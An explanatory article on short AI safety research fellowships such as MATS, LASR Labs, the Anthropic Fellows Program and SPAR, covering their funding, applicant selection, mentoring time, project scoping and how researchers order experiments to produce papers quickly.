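# Fixed-Length Research Fellowships in AI Safety and How They Produce Papers Quickly

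## How short safety research fellowships are set up

A fixed-length research fellowship in AI safety pays or supports a newcomer to do research for a few months under an experienced researcher, usually on a single project, and ends on a date set in advance. AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, such as by testing models for dangerous behaviour or studying their internal workings. The largest of the four programmes compared here is MATS, based in Berkeley and London. The others are LASR Labs in London, the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, and SPAR, which is part-time and remote. These programmes aim for a first piece of research in three or four months, while a doctorate, the usual training for a researcher, takes several years.

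### Who brings what

Participants, called fellows (or "scholars" in older MATS documents), contribute their time. MATS requires 40 hours a week for 12 weeks but no earlier experience of AI safety, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Past participants at LASR Labs range from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google. Most fellows want a way into the field, and LASR offers them "a published result and evidence that you can do research".

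Mentors provide a research agenda and judgment about which problems are worth pursuing, which people in the field call research taste. Most mentors have a full-time job elsewhere, often at an AI company or a safety research organisation, so they spend much less time on the research than the fellows do. A MATS mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and answers messages in between. Over 12 weeks, that is at least 12 hours of meetings, compared with 480 hours of work by the fellow. Some mentors give two or three times as much time.

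In return, the mentor gets labour on questions the mentor cares about. SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* tells prospective mentors that they will get help with their projects. When Anthropic introduced its fellowship pilot, it wrote that supporting outside talent had already sped up progress on its safety priorities. The programme also helps the company recruit. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows joined it full-time.

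The programme provides money, office space and often housing, and it selects both the fellows and the mentors. MATS's job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) compares the role to grantmaking, because the person hired proposes how many fellows each mentor and research agenda should get. MATS aims to get more people working on AI risk, a field it considers short of talent.

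MATS also employs research managers, who help fellows plan, keep to schedule and get past obstacles. Setting the research direction is still mainly the mentor's job. In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked mostly with extension fellows in London in 2025 describes meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week to go over progress, set goals for the next week and work out what to ask the mentor. Reading drafts and sorting out practical problems takes roughly another hour per fellow, unevenly spread. At those rates, a fellow may well get more time from the manager than from the mentor. The same manager found it hard to push back on fellows' plans, and warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow towards uninformative experiments. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), another job advertisement, mentions that some managers have become co-authors of papers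 they supported.

### Preprints, workshop papers and main-conference papers

When a programme reports that its fellows "published", the word can cover three quite different things.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without peer review, usually on the server arXiv, so they largely control when it appears. A workshop paper has passed a lighter review for a smaller event attached to a conference, which often accepts short papers and early results. A main-conference paper has passed full peer review at a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In machine learning, these conferences have the standing that journals have in most other sciences. Their reviews take months, so a fellow who starts a project in June will rarely have an acceptance by the end of August.

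"Published at NeurIPS" can mean the main conference or one of its workshops. LASR Labs reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025 and a best-paper award at an ICML workshop the same year. It accepts a main-conference paper, a workshop paper or a preprint as a project's output, so a team can meet the requirement before any reviewer outside the programme has assessed the result.

Authorship matters to fellows because they use papers to find jobs. The first author of a machine-learning paper is by convention the person who did most of the work, and co-first authors share that credit.

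### How MATS grew, and what it offers now

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial with a single mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative paid participants for ten hours a week over six weeks. They worked through a reading list by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, then explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually a blog post. Hubinger judged the results and decided who went on to two months of original research. MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", and the organisers wanted theoretical work, reasoned from first principles, rather than experiments. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for the two-month programme.

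MATS's *Summer 2022* reports that the first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, and ran for five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. MATS's *Winter 2023* reports 58 fellows, 17 mentors and a new research coaching team. MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to be mentors. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned. In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three, and it now takes about 300 fellows a year. Since 2021, 631 people have taken part.

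The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four in summer 2022 to 1.2 in summer 2026 because the number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows. Mentors often supervise in groups, and one fellow may count towards several of them, so the ratio does not mean that nearly every fellow now has their own mentor. But cohorts no longer depend on a handful of supervisors, as the early ones did.

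MATS now stands for "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security". The program has seven broad tracks, including theory, empirical research, policy and biosecurity. Each track contains streams, and each stream has one mentor or group of mentors with its own research agenda and fellows.

Every MATS project begins in the main phase, whose length has varied. It lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026. The autumn phase lasted ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS's published schedule. The winter 2027 cohort starts on 19 January and returns to 12 weeks. Fellows usually submit a research plan around the middle of the phase and present their work at a symposium at the end. The plan covers the danger the project addresses, how the research is supposed to help, and what the fellow will deliver.

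MATS has quickly increased its funding for fellows. For summer 2026, it offered a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 for compute, which means rented processors and paid access to AI models. For winter 2027, the stipend is $19,200, or $1,600 a week, although the MATS homepage still lists the older rate of $1,250 a week. The application page lists $24,000 for compute, while the MATS announcement lists compute limits of $8,000 a month for non-technical tracks and $16,000 a month for technical ones. MATS also covers housing, travel and weekday meals. At the listed figures, the winter stipend and compute total $43,200 per fellow, excluding those expenses and the cost of research managers.

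After the main phase, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months to continue their research with more independence. MATS arranges the funding, currently $7,680 a month for living costs plus additional compute. It selects fellows based on their mentor's endorsement and a review of their work so far, and has accepted about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts.

About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into the extension after the 12-week main phase. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. This is consistent with three in four fellows staying for another 26 weeks, in which case the average fellow would spend about 20 weeks in the extension and 12 in the main phase. A MATS paper may therefore come from three months' work or from more than a year's.

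### Four programmes compared

The other programmes divide up the time and the work differently.

| Programme | Length | Team size | Who proposes the project | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 or 12 weeks full-time; optional extension of 6 to 12 months | Usually one fellow per project; some collaborate within a stream | Mentor, fellow or both, depending on the stream | Research plan and a presentation at the closing symposium |
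| LASR Labs | 13 weeks full-time | Three or four | LASR presents a handful of projects; participants state preferences | A paper, submitted as a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months full-time (6 in the pilot) | Not specified | Anthropic mentors pitch ideas; fellows choose and shape them | A public output, such as a paper |
| SPAR | 3 months at 5 to 20 hours a week, with options to extend | Varies by project | Mentors | Midterm and final reports (2025 round); a closing Demo Day |

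LASR participants spend the first week comparing projects and the remaining 12 weeks doing the research and writing the paper. The programme pays each of them £15,000 towards living costs in London and covers food, office space and flights.

Anthropic's programme has changed the most since it began. The pilot, whose first fellows started in March 2025, was meant to take 10 to 15 people for six months, and Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish with a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. More than 200 fellows have now taken part. The current version lasts four months, has a looser stated aim (see the table), and provides about $15,000 a month for compute. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic paid a stipend of $3,850 a week, about three times what MATS paid that summer, though MATS also provided housing.

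SPAR asks the least of its participants and requires no research experience. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. In 2025, SPAR described itself as a volunteer programme and said that a project could take from 5 to 100 hours of work a week in total, so the largest projects needed at least five mentees.

A fellowship's length is a poor guide to how much work goes into a paper. At 40 hours a week, a MATS fellow has 480 hours in the 12-week main phase, and an Anthropic fellow has nearly 700 in four months. A LASR team of three or four has between 1,440 and 1,920 hours after its opening week, while a single SPAR mentee has between 65 and 260. A MATS fellow who takes a six-month extension has about 1,500 hours in total, close to the figure for a LASR team of three. These rough figures leave out mentors' time and any overtime.

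### Promising a paper or training a researcher

LASR promises a paper and organises its 13 weeks around writing and submitting one. It contrasts itself with programmes built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. If a team has nothing to submit in the last week, the programme has missed its target, even if the participants learned a lot.

In its call for the summer 2025 cohort, MATS (2025) said its main goal was to help participants develop as alignment researchers, and neither of the two milestones in the main phase is a paper. Its evaluation of fellows fits this aim. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. The figure measures mentors' opinions of fellows' ability rather than the number of papers they produced. By this standard, a fellow whose 12-week project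 fails but who then gets a job in safety research is a success.

These fellowships aim both to produce papers and to train researchers, but the balance varies. MATS advertises its fellows' papers (more than 220 so far, according to its homepage), and LASR wants its papers to lead to jobs. Anthropic seems to want a publishable result and a possible recruit about equally. SPAR leans more toward training, though it has asked for written reports so that others can read about the work. The balance affects how to interpret a program's publication rate. A low rate would be a serious problem for LASR but would matter less for MATS, provided that its fellows went on to do good research.

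### Three proposed causes of speed

Many fellows in these programmes finish research quickly, even though they are newcomers and get only an hour or so of a mentor's time each week. Three features of the programmes might explain this.

Three features of short fellowships may help fellows produce papers quickly. The first is mentor triage, in which an experienced mentor chooses which applicants, project ideas and early results to pursue, so that fellows lose less time on work that is unlikely to succeed. The second is scoping, in which the mentor and fellow narrow the research question until it can be answered in the available weeks. For instance, they might test one behaviour in a few existing models instead of asking how models behave in general. The third is a fixed end date, such as a symposium or submission deadline, which forces fellows to decide when to stop running experiments and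 start writing. Researchers without a deadline can put off that decision for months.

Triage, scoping and the effect of a fixed end date are hard to separate in an actual project. A mentor who drops half of a plan in the second week is doing both triage and scoping, probably because of the end date.

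## Choosing people and projects, and dropping what fails

A fellowship programme chooses its mentors, and so the kinds of research it will support, before fellows apply. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to mentor at MATS. Together they asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to admit 80. According to a MATS post written mainly by Daniel Filan, 12 advisors from across the field scored the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged seven or more, plus some between five and seven to keep the research varied. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI models, made up 28% of the applicants but only 18% of the 38 mentors MATS accepted.

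MATS picks advisors, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, who often pick their own projects. Filan calls this a "chain of trust". MATS at first kept the advisors' names private, but named 10 of the 12 after a reader objected that outsiders couldn't check the chain from summary statistics.

### Nanda's research trial

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out how AI models arrive at their outputs. He has supervised about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, and selects them by watching them do research.

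In August 2025 Nanda asked applicants to choose an interpretability problem and spend about 12 hours on it, or 20 at most. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary, and general reading beforehand did not count toward the limit. He wanted to see a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. His ideal application taught him something new. He encouraged applicants to use AI tools because they would use such tools in the job. MATS's general application forbids AI-written answers unless a particular test allows them.

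About 32 people then joined a five-week online exploration phase with a stipend. For the first three weeks they worked part-time, reading papers, attending talks and trying projects of a few days with other candidates. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight people for the 12-week main phase, based largely on their sprint projects. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same steps and numbers for the following round. In winter 2023–24, Nanda had already taken 30 people into a similar training phase and ten of them into the main phase.

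Each selection stage takes more of everyone's time than the last and is closer to the real job. A CV mostly shows what someone has had the chance to do. A 12-hour task shows whether they can form and test a hypothesis on their own, and a two-week sprint also shows how they react when an experiment fails.

The sprint also gives successful candidates a head start. In winter 2023–24, the pairs who were selected continued their sprint projects in the main phase. Such pairs start with a problem, some first results and a mentor who knows the work. The sprint for the January 2026 cohort ended in October, so a project that continued from it was more than two months old on the official first day. Counting only the 12 weeks therefore overstates how quickly these papers are produced.

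Most of the burden falls on the candidates. About three in four people who enter the exploration phase do not get a place with Nanda, and he warns that some find the competition very stressful. He also cannot give 30 people much individual guidance. But in the summer 2025 round, five of the people he turned down found other mentors at MATS through taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects.

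### MATS's central review

Until recently, most other MATS streams reviewed their own applicants, which took a lot of mentors' time. One applicant received interview invitations from 12 mentors in 2024 and offers from five, then took a different opportunity (*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*).

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, after a partial trial in the previous cohort. The most detailed account is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of application records, mentors' ratings and alumni data from five cohorts, generated on 10 May 2026. No named author vouches for its figures, but it lists its own data errors, and signed MATS publications support some of its findings.

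About 2,200 people applied. They first described their background and chose broad research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For empirical research, which means running experiments on AI models, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

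Half of the technical score was for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. Roughly the top 600 applicants could then apply to specific streams. Mentors ranked these applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. About one in 18 of all the original applicants received an offer.

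Screening applicants by a central score saves mentors from reading applications that have almost no chance. Among applicants who reached the last stage, streams hardly ever ranked anyone whose score was in the bottom tenths. The analysis measures how well the score predicts whether a stream will rank an applicant using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The AUC was 0.82 across all applicants, but that figure is partly circular because a low score kept most people from reaching the streams. Among those who did reach them, it was 0.68, so the score is useful but far from decisive.

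MATS also tried a test of research taste. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes the autumn 2026 version, which gave applicants a fictional AI scenario and asked them to suggest hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to pursue first. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test was optional for each stream in summer 2026 and that about 394 applicants took it. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the better half of the test raised the AUC by about 0.05, an improvement that could be due to chance.

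Applying through a central process does not necessarily take less time. The autumn 2026 account's author spent two hours on the first form but 35 to 40 hours in total, mostly on essays for nine streams and interview preparation. Eight streams rejected the author, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them despite a coding score of 435 out of 600, which the author believed was among the lowest. Nanda's first task takes about half as long as that full application, and applicants spend nearly all of the time on research.

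Nanda's judgment of people sometimes differs from the central score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through the central review, 14 of whom fell below the cut-off. A stream ranked eight of those 14 (57%) and five of the nine who passed (56%), so passing made almost no difference in this group. These figures can't show whether Nanda's judgment or the central score was better, because the sample is very small and some of the rankings may have come from Nanda himself.

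### What predicts a fellow's performance

Predicting which applicants mentors will choose is easier than predicting who will do well. During the programme, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares each fellow's average rating with their score on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* does the same for everything recorded in the applications. The last column below gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model explains.

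| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (rank correlation) | All application features and mentors' ratings (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.26 |

In all three cohorts, applicants with higher coding scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors did not rate them more highly afterwards.

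The MATS retrospective on winter 2023–24, which has eight named authors, supports the first part. It reports that 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect coding score, compared with 15% of applicants. The finding about later performance comes from the unsigned records.

The data suggest that, among applicants good enough to be admitted, a higher coding score is a poor reason to prefer one over another. They don't show that coding is unimportant, because they cover only people who got in, most of whom could code well. Mentors may also have admitted weaker coders who had some other outstanding strength, which would hide any benefit from coding within this group. One mentor in winter 2023–24 turned down an applicant with a perfect coding score and another with a near-perfect one, and later said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

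The unnamed author concludes that application features explain less than 25% of the variation, although two of the three R² figures are higher than that. But R² tends to be too high when the group is this small. The summer 2025 model used at least seven features to explain the ratings of 67 people, and seven columns of random numbers would be expected to give an R² of about 0.11. The standard correction reduces those two figures from 0.34 to about 0.26 and from 0.26 to about 0.15, so the conclusion is roughly right. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

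Part of the problem may be the ratings themselves. When a mentor gives a fellow a high mark for one quality, the other marks tend to be high too, and a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation. A generous mentor and a strict one could also give the same fellow quite different marks, a difference that no application form could predict.

Mentors seem to learn something from an applicant's work that the central score misses. The Megastream, a large MATS stream whose mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, gives promising applicants a five-hour research-engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds almost no correlation (0.05) between the central score and the test result among the 87 people who completed it. The six who received offers averaged 31.8 on the test, while the 80 rejected after it averaged 22.2. The two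 groups' central scores were much closer, at 2.87 and 2.72. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which makes any correlation harder to see.

The central review therefore looks reasonable for removing applicants with little chance, but poor for choosing among the best. Nanda's sprint should be better for choosing among the best because it closely resembles the job. But the analysis leaves his stream out of its stream-by-stream comparisons, so there is no equivalent figure to check this against.

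### Three ways to choose a project

In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' projects, though some assigned a topic or offered a list.

The Megastream starts with pitches, as the Anthropic Fellows Program does. According to MATS's page for summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations present projects they would like to see done. Fellows can also pitch ideas, and then have about a week to de-risk and try out projects before they state their preferences. From the second week each fellow has a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the main mentor and makes the decisions at its key milestones. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the same procedure for the stream, which it now calls the Anthropic Stream.

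When mentors pitch ideas, fellows skip most of the search for a problem. The mentor has already thought about the idea and wants to know the answer, which probably makes it easier for the fellow to get the mentor's attention later. The trial week also screens out weak ideas with little effort. If an idea fails after three days, fellows can leave it off their list, and nobody has to cancel a project. But because fellows choose from ideas they are given, they get a week's practice at judging other people's ideas and may get none at coming up with their own.

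LASR Labs compares projects more slowly, over an opening week it calls week 0. Participants criticise each project, including how it is supposed to reduce risk, before LASR Labs sorts them into teams by preference. LASR says that learning to tell which projects are promising often takes many years, so a week can only be an introduction. The comparison takes up one of the programme's 13 weeks, or 120 to 160 hours of work for a team of three or four, but it makes participants think about several research agendas before they commit to one. They can still choose only from LASR's shortlist, and a participant whose favourite project attracts no teammates will presumably end up on another.

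Team Shard, a MATS stream led by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, expects fellows to do much more of the searching. The mentors talk through ideas with them, but MATS's *Team Shard* tells applicants that they should mostly work things out for themselves between meetings. Fellows run small experiments and drop most of the ideas, which can take several weeks of the main phase. This arrangement takes the most time, and a fellow could easily reach the halfway point with little to show. It also gives fellows the most practice at choosing problems, with an experienced researcher there to tell them when an idea is weak.

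Other MATS streams fall between these. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, subject to the mentor's agreement, and lets them try several projects in the first week. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, most fellows work on more than one project.

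Mismatched expectations can waste time under any arrangement. In the summer 2023 cohort, some fellows hesitated at the start because they were waiting for mentors to give them a direction, while the mentors wanted them to find their own. Others received a ready-made project and wanted more freedom.

A pitched project is probably the best choice for a fellow who needs a paper quickly. It prepares them less well for running a research agenda, because someone else has already made the hardest decision, which is what to work on. How much this matters depends on the fellow's next job. A new member of a large safety team may not need to invent a project for some time, while an independent researcher has to do it immediately.

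### Lending research taste

Nanda explains why an hour or so of a mentor's time each week can be enough to affect a full-time project. Research taste is slow to acquire, he argues, because feedback on it is slow. A researcher often finds out within minutes that their code is faulty, and may find out in a few days that an experiment was poorly designed, but may need months to realise that they picked a poor problem. Few people have gone through that last cycle many times. Using taste takes very little time, though, because a researcher who has seen a certain kind of idea fail before can point out the problem in a short conversation.

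Suppose two fellows find a pattern inside a model that appears whenever the model gives a false answer, and they want to call it a lie detector. A mentor might ask whether the false answers are also longer than the true ones, which the fellows can check in an afternoon. If length explains the pattern, they have lost only a few days of work and can stop before building a paper on it.

Nanda meets each pair for 1.5 hours a week and answers some questions on Slack. Over 12 weeks, a pair works at least 960 hours and spends 18 of them, less than 2%, in these meetings. Meeting four pairs takes him six hours a week. He uses the meetings to help fellows choose between directions, abandon dead ends, design cleaner experiments and think of other explanations for their results. He also points them to papers they have missed. Former fellows have told him that he is good at finding flaws in ideas, that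 he can be blunt, and that he expects people to work independently.

Team Shard organizes its week around Thursday meetings. In early 2026, each project had just under an hour to present its latest experiments, discuss the results and plan the following week. Many experiments ended at these meetings. Fellows sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have succeeded, which was discouraging but kept them from spending another day on it. The mentors also pushed them to work faster and aim higher. Turner and Cloud say in *Team Shard* that each of them also meets with each fellow for about 45 minutes a week, and that the whole team has lunch together. A fellow therefore gets about 90 minutes of these individual meetings a week, the same as a pair gets from Nanda.

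Frequent meetings limit how much time a fellow can waste on a bad idea. If only the mentor can see the flaw, and the fellow starts on the idea at a random point between weekly meetings, about three and a half days will pass on average before the mentor can point it out. With monthly meetings, the average is about two weeks, a sixth of a 12-week project. Messages between meetings shorten the delay if the mentor replies.

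Mentors can only judge what fellows show them, however. If a fellow leaves out a failed control or misreads a graph, the mentor's advice will probably be wrong. Distance can make this worse, because a mentor on another continent cannot see that a fellow is stuck, and fellows are often tempted to hide it. Even experienced researchers misjudge ideas, and a mentor who rejects a good idea in week three may never learn that it was good.

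Fellows also lose access to their mentor's research taste when the fellowship ends, except for what they have learned of it. Nanda advises predicting the mentor's answer before asking a question, comparing the two, and then paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with the summary. A fellow who only does what the mentor suggests may finish the paper just as quickly but learn much less.

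### How fellows rate their mentors

MATS reports that its winter 2023–24 fellows rated their mentoring 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% named it the most valuable part of the programme. The median fellow reported two hours of communication with their mentor each week, but the average was three because a few fellows got far more than the rest.

MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 people who replied (46% of those eligible), 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same about their peers. Alumni still working in the field may have been more likely to reply.

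The high rating for peers makes sense, because they also help fellows decide which ideas to pursue. In early 2026, one fellow avoided pursuing two ideas after other fellows mentioned at dinner that people elsewhere were already working on them. A mentor who met with the fellow once a week might not have heard about either overlap in time.

The same survey found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. Both findings fit Nanda's account. A mentor with little time may have excellent taste, but fellows cannot benefit from it if nobody looks at their results until the experiments are finished. An inexperienced mentor may be available every day and still miss the warning signs, or see them and not know how to tell a fellow to stop. MATS observed that the most valuable mentors had both time and experience, and that several of them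 were safety researchers at leading AI companies.

Mentors like that are scarce, and mentoring takes time from their own research. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would slow down their own projects. MATS was short of money that winter and sometimes preferred to give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a newer mentor a first. Nanda had ten fellows. When experienced mentors take on more fellows, more people benefit from their judgment, but each fellow gets less of it.

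### Triage or talent?

Fellows might produce papers quickly because mentors steer them well, or because programmes admit people who would have done good research anyway. MATS says it admits only about 4 to 7% of applicants. Fellows who are new to AI safety often have research experience. Of the 33 people in four recent groups of Nanda's, nine were machine-learning doctoral students or recent graduates, and others were postdocs or former software engineers, though seven were undergraduates. In summer 2025, five of his eight fellows had little experience of interpretability, and by halfway through the fellowship some of the group had contributed to well-known results.

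About 24 people whom Nanda turned down had spent only five weeks in his programme, yet eight to ten of them wrote papers from their sprint projects. This suggests that much of the ability was there before the main phase. But Nanda had already picked them from a larger pool and helped them with those papers, so their results don't show what people achieve without a mentor.

Application data predict fellows' performance only weakly, but this does not prove that mentoring makes the difference. One plausible explanation, offered in the unsigned MATS analysis, is that much of a fellow's performance depends on what happens after admission, such as the project and the fit with the mentor. It is equally possible that the application forms fail to measure some kinds of ability, or that the ratings are mostly noise.

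MATS accepted 15% of applicants for winter 2023–24 and 4.3% for summer 2025, but mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Stricter selection may have stopped helping at some point. Mentors may also have raised their standards as fellows improved, so the steady ratings don't show whether stricter selection helped.

A fairer test would compare people who only just got in with people who only just missed out. The central cut-off at 600 can't be used for this, because no stream ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring empirical applicants who passed it in the normal way. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a better comparison group. Over two years, MATS could compare what they publish with what the lowest-ranked fellows who received offers publish. Some people on the waiting list will have joined other fellowships,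 which would make MATS look less useful than it is. The comparison would also measure the combined effect of mentor, money, peers and office, so it could not isolate the effect of triage.

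## Cutting a question down to fit the time

A mentor and fellow who have agreed on a topic still need a question they can answer in about 12 weeks. "Do AI models behave differently when they think someone is testing them?" is a topic that a research group could spend years on, and a fellow who starts there can't tell in week four whether the project is going well.

Most of the advice mentors give about scoping comes down to five decisions, which fit on one page. The fellow states a single claim, for example that one model refuses harmful requests more often when the prompt looks like a safety test than when it looks like ordinary use. They leave out other models, other behaviours and the reasons for the difference. They also write down what result would refute the claim, such as a difference of less than ten percentage points across 300 matched pairs of prompts. A fellow who hasn't fixed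 this number in advance will be tempted to call a three-point difference in week seven a finding.

Then the fellow looks for the quickest test that could show the idea won't work. Here, that might mean spending an afternoon typing 20 pairs of prompts into a chat window. Twenty pairs are far too few to measure a ten-point difference. But if the model refuses all 40 prompts, the fellow can't tell whether the test cue affects refusals, and needs to find milder requests before writing any code.

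Finally, the fellow and mentor set two dates. On the first, perhaps at the end of week three, they will change course if they don't have a particular result. On the second, they will start the final checks and writing. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has supervised fellows from MATS and other programmes, estimates in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more to write, and that first-time authors need the longer end of that range. Much of this time goes on running experiments that authors discover they need when they try to explain their results. A first-time author with 12 weeks therefore has about eight for everything else.

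Experiments cannot show whether the claim is worth testing, so Perez asks people whose judgment he trusts. He sends them a two-page document describing the problem, a possible solution and the planned experiments. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview from early 2024, he explains that the most useful reply at this stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely.

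### When to settle on a claim

A fellow usually can't fill in that page on the first day. Nanda divides research into four phases. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem or gets one from a mentor. In exploration, they run quick experiments to find out which questions make sense. Understanding begins once they have a specific hypothesis to test. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims, gather enough evidence to persuade a sceptic, and write them up.

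A project should narrow to a single claim when exploration turns into understanding. Nanda finds that researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan should be. In his experience, newcomers get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis when they are still exploring. They would do better to look at more data.

Exploration needs its own limits because a curious person can explore indefinitely. Nanda suggests that a researcher who has learned nothing new for two days should seriously consider doing something else. He advises beginners to work in one- or two-week sprints and to drop the project after each sprint unless it is going very well. Stopping by default is a good idea because people can nearly always find a reason to continue.

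Perez describes a common trap in which a project makes some progress but never produces a clear result. Continuing always looks useful compared with doing nothing. He therefore keeps other promising projects in mind and compares the current one with those. This also makes it emotionally easier to leave a project, since he is moving to one he finds more exciting.

### Trying the quickest version first

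For research on how language models behave, Perez has a fixed order for trying out an idea:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and improve the instructions in response to their mistakes.
2. Add one to ten good examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt.
3. Find a labelled dataset and put as many of its examples as possible into the prompt.
4. Have the model answer many times, and keep the answer that another model scores highest.
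5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples.
6. Use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good outputs.

Perez skips a step only if he has a very strong reason. Reinforcement learning comes last because the runs take longer, cost more and need more complicated code. The earlier steps can also expose problems in the later ones. For example, picking the highest-scoring of many answers shows whether the scoring model gives high scores to nonsense, without the researcher having to train anything. Perez thinks choosing the quickest test can yield at least ten times as much information per hour. He designed the order for getting models to do something, and offers it to interpretability researchers only as an example of how to prioritise.

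Speed also depends on how long each experiment runs. Perez tries to keep frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that he can start one in the evening and plan the next from its results in the morning. To shorten them, he uses a smaller model or tests on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. Over eight working weeks, a fellow who gets results every day can go through 40 rounds of experiment and revision, compared with eight for a fellow who waits a week for each result. Perez treats it as a warning sign when a round takes more than a day or when the first result takes a month of preparation.

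His own work on testing models for undesirable traits, such as a stated wish for power, shows how much the quick version can change a project. He was paying a data company to write the test questions, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would have language models write the questions over the weekend. He finished the weekend with hundreds of working tests and dropped his other main project to pursue them.

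Perez also advises junior researchers against dividing their time between projects. Keeping up with a project's code, papers and meetings takes a fixed number of hours, and he guesses that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project gets almost nothing else done on it. If he is right, SPAR's part-time mentees, who work 5 to 20 hours a week, need much smaller questions than full-time fellows do.

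### Which step to do first

The principle behind Perez's order, to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) applies it to projects in which several steps must all succeed. Steinhardt used to start with the easiest step. He often finished all the easy parts, then found an obstacle in the hard one that made the earlier work useless.

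Take an invented project with two steps. Step A, building a dataset, takes four weeks and succeeds with probability 0.9. Step B, getting a new way of measuring something to work, takes one week and succeeds with probability 0.4. The project needs both, and the team gives up as soon as one fails. The expected time is

A first: 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks

B first: 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 weeks

The team does the second step only if the first one works. In either order, the chance of success is 0.36 and a successful project takes five weeks, so the order only affects how long a failed project takes. If A would work but B would fail, a team that starts with A finds out after five weeks, while a team that starts with B finds out after one. Two such ideas in a row would take up ten weeks of a fellowship if the team started with A each time, or two weeks if it started with B.

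The same comparison gives a general rule. Let t be the length of a step and p its probability of success. Doing step 1 before step 2 takes less time on average if

t₁ + p₁t₂ < t₂ + p₂t₁

Rearranging gives t₁(1 − p₂) < t₂(1 − p₁), and dividing both sides by t₁t₂ gives

(1 − p₁)/t₁ > (1 − p₂)/t₂

So the team should start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per week of work. In the example, that ratio is 0.1/4 = 0.025 for A and 0.6/1 = 0.6 for B.

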